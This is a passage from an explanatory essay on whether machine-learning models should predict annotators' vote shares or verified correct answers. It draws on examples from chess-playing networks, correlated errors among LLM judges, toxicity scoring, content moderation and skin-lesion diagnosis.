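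It is less clear why the third network failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make more similar moves, so fewer individual errors cancel out. In positions common enough to measure, moves did vary least in the games of players up to 1500. But there were only three networks, and a small network that never sees the board might struggle to get far past 1500 regardless of which games it learned from. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human ability.

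Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with invented facts so that they could control what each expert knew. They simulated 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors on the rest. A language model trained on the experts' statements answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose the most probable answer, but close to the experts' 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

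### Why shared errors defeat the effect

Taking the most probable answer corrects scattered errors, but it repeats a mistake that most annotators share. If two thirds of annotators give the same wrong answer to the question about Philadelphia, sampling gives the right answer a third of the time, while taking the most probable answer never does.

*SIMIT* (2026) reports a similar result for models that train on their own majority answer to a question. If a model initially gives one answer at least 75% of the time and samples 32 answers per round, there is at least a 98% chance that it will still favor that answer after ten rounds, whether or not the answer is correct. This applies when the model trains on only one question. Training on many questions together can do better, because what the model learns from one may help with another.

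Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem either. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of the share of N voters who are right, when each is right with probability p and the average correlation between them is ρ:

variance = (p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With independent voters, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Dividing N by the second bracket gives the number of independent voters who would provide the same precision. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, so together they provide about as much precision as 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of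 such judges would provide less precision than five independent ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which model is right.

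Abreu and colleagues describe how a model can avoid shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose accountants write 90% of the text on arithmetic and doctors write 90% of the text on medicine. Each group is right 95% of the time in its own field and 45% in the other, so a member of either group averages 70% over the two fields. A model that samples from the mixture is right 90% of the time in both fields, without needing a low temperature, because the better-informed group wrote most of the text on each. This advantage depends on who chose to write about each field, so an annotation project that assigns questions at random removes it.

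### The case for the target and the case against it

Defenders of predicting the annotator distribution point out that anyone can test such a prediction, even without a theory of rudeness. If a model predicts that 70% of a pool will call a comment rude and only 55% of 200 new annotators do, the prediction was almost certainly wrong, since the standard error is about three percentage points. A claim that the comment has a 0.967 probability of being "truly" rude is much harder to test. Defenders add that the prediction claims nothing beyond the data. For example, saying that 30% of people answer 398 to an arithmetic problem does not imply that 398 is correct.

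Critics object that a model trained this way reproduces common mistakes. Defenders reply that predicting a mistake is different from making it. For example, a teacher might want to know that three in ten pupils will answer 398 so that she can explain the step they miss. Vote shares also preserve information that majority labels discard, and a developer could use it to correct for errors later.

This is a good reply for the teacher, but someone who asks a chatbot for the product wants an answer rather than a forecast of other people's answers. A later correction also needs information that the vote shares don't include, such as whether people made their errors independently.

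The other main objection is that readers will take the number as the probability that the label is true. Perspective's toxicity score, for example, is supposed to be the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, so a score of 0.8 should mean that eight readers in ten would. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, instead describes the score as based on a text's similarity to comments that people have called toxic. AlgorithmWatch, in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, reported that the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" had a 32% probability of being toxic, compared with 3% when "a French man" replaced "a Black woman".

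Defenders can say that the solution is to describe more clearly what the model's probability refers to. People also misread the percentages in weather forecasts. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten days with similar conditions, but New York was the only city where most people chose this interpretation. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people are confused largely because forecasters don't say what class of events the percentage refers to.

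A better label would also have exposed the problem with the score for the sentence about the Black woman. The claim that 32% of readers would find the sentence toxic looks wrong immediately, and a survey could test it, whereas "32% probability of being toxic" is too vague to test.

But the labels displayed with scores get shortened. Coral's software, for example, shows moderators a "Toxic Probability Score", which doesn't mention the readers. Developers should therefore expect people to see only a percentage, and should consider how they will interpret it. A patient who sees "malignant: 70%" will think she has a 70% chance of having cancer, so the system should predict her chance of having cancer, even if a more careful label could have made it accurate to show a vote share.

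The defenders' claim that the prediction describes only the data also weakens once somebody applies the prediction to new readers, because doing so assumes that they resemble the annotators. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed the 17,280 people whose ratings Gordon and colleagues later used for jury learning. People who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A score for the average participant would therefore understate how likely members of a support forum for harassment victims are to find a comment toxic.

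Predicting a random annotator's answer seems to be the right target when the consequences of a decision depend on what people in a known pool would say. If the consequences depend on something else, the annotators' answers are only evidence about it, and the developer needs a reason to think they are good evidence.

### Forecasting reactions and applying rules

The annotator distribution is most clearly the right target when the goal is to predict how an audience will react. The forecast should then include people who react badly to a comment because they missed the sarcasm, even if they are the majority. The annotators should be a random sample of the audience and should see the comment as the audience will see it. The prediction could be labeled "Estimated share of this forum's readers who would call this comment rude: 70%". If the annotators were crowd workers, it should be described as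 an estimate for crowd workers.

An annotator's answer may still not be the reaction that matters. Perspective defines a toxic comment partly as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A platform that cares mainly about people leaving could record whether readers leave and train a model on that data with the same loss. The model's output would then estimate the share of readers who would leave.

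Applying a written rule requires different labels. People answer differently when asked whether a comment has a certain feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule, so a developer should ask annotators whether the comment breaks the rule. The annotators should also be people the platform would trust to make the decision, such as trained moderators who can see the whole conversation. A suitable label is "Estimated share of trained moderators who would rule that this comment breaks rule 4: 70%". Balagopalan and colleagues also recommend that developers publish the question annotators answered and that users test a model on rulings from their own setting.

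Sampling from the model's predictions is a poor way to make rulings because it treats identical cases differently. If 70% of moderators would remove a comment, two people who posted the same words would get different rulings 42% of the time. A platform that assigns each complaint to a random moderator already has this problem, and a model that imitates a random moderator would have it too. Applying a fixed rule to the predicted share of moderators and sending close cases to a panel would be fairer.

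Legal systems have such rules, and Balagopalan and colleagues mention the requirement that a jury be unanimous. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 90% chance of voting to convict, all twelve would do so only about 28% of the time. Real jurors deliberate, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows that a read-out can require far more than a majority.

The platform should also avoid counting the harm of a wrongful removal twice. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators already give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. If so, their votes reflect that harm, and a threshold of 0.8 that the platform chose for the same reason would make its decisions more lenient than it intended.

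### Diagnosing conditions and answering factual questions

When doctors can later verify a condition, the target should be the verified result. For skin lesions, a developer can use the same cross-entropy loss but train on biopsy results instead of dermatologists' opinions. One result per patient is enough, and the best prediction is the proportion of lesions with the same appearance that are malignant.

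Suppose dermatologists always call a certain type of lesion benign, but 10% of such lesions are malignant. If missing a malignant lesion is 20 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of malignancy is above 1/21, or about 5%. A model of the dermatologists' votes would predict 0%, which implies no biopsy, while a model of the verified results would predict 10%, which implies a biopsy.

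Doctors make shared errors of this kind. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) compared physicians' decisions to test for heart attack with an algorithm's predictions of risk, then checked both against patients' outcomes. Physicians tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and too few whose risk was high. The paper offers suggestive evidence that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain. A larger panel of physicians with the same habits would make the same errors.

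Verified results don't represent all lesions, because dermatologists biopsy the ones that worry them. An accurate label would therefore be "Of biopsied lesions that looked like this, 10% were malignant". In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) also warn that health data measure patients' characteristics and outcomes imperfectly, which can lead algorithms to reproduce or magnify existing errors. A vote share is still useful to a hospital that wants to know which photographs its doctors will disagree about, but its label should be "Estimated share of dermatologists who would call this malignant".

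For factual questions, the target should be the correct answer. Developers can get the label for 17 × 24 from a calculator and the label for a state capital from an atlas. If checking every answer is impractical, they can check a random sample and measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The statement "Probability that this answer is correct: 97%" is justified if about 97% of the answers given that probability are correct on similar questions.

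Annotators' answers can be useful training data when nobody can check enough of the facts. If errors are scattered, a model can learn the annotator distribution and answer with its most probable class, as the chess networks did at low temperature. The system should say "70% of the people asked gave this answer" unless someone has tested the number against correct answers. If most annotators said Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, a statement like this would be true, but it wouldn't help someone who needs to know the actual capital.
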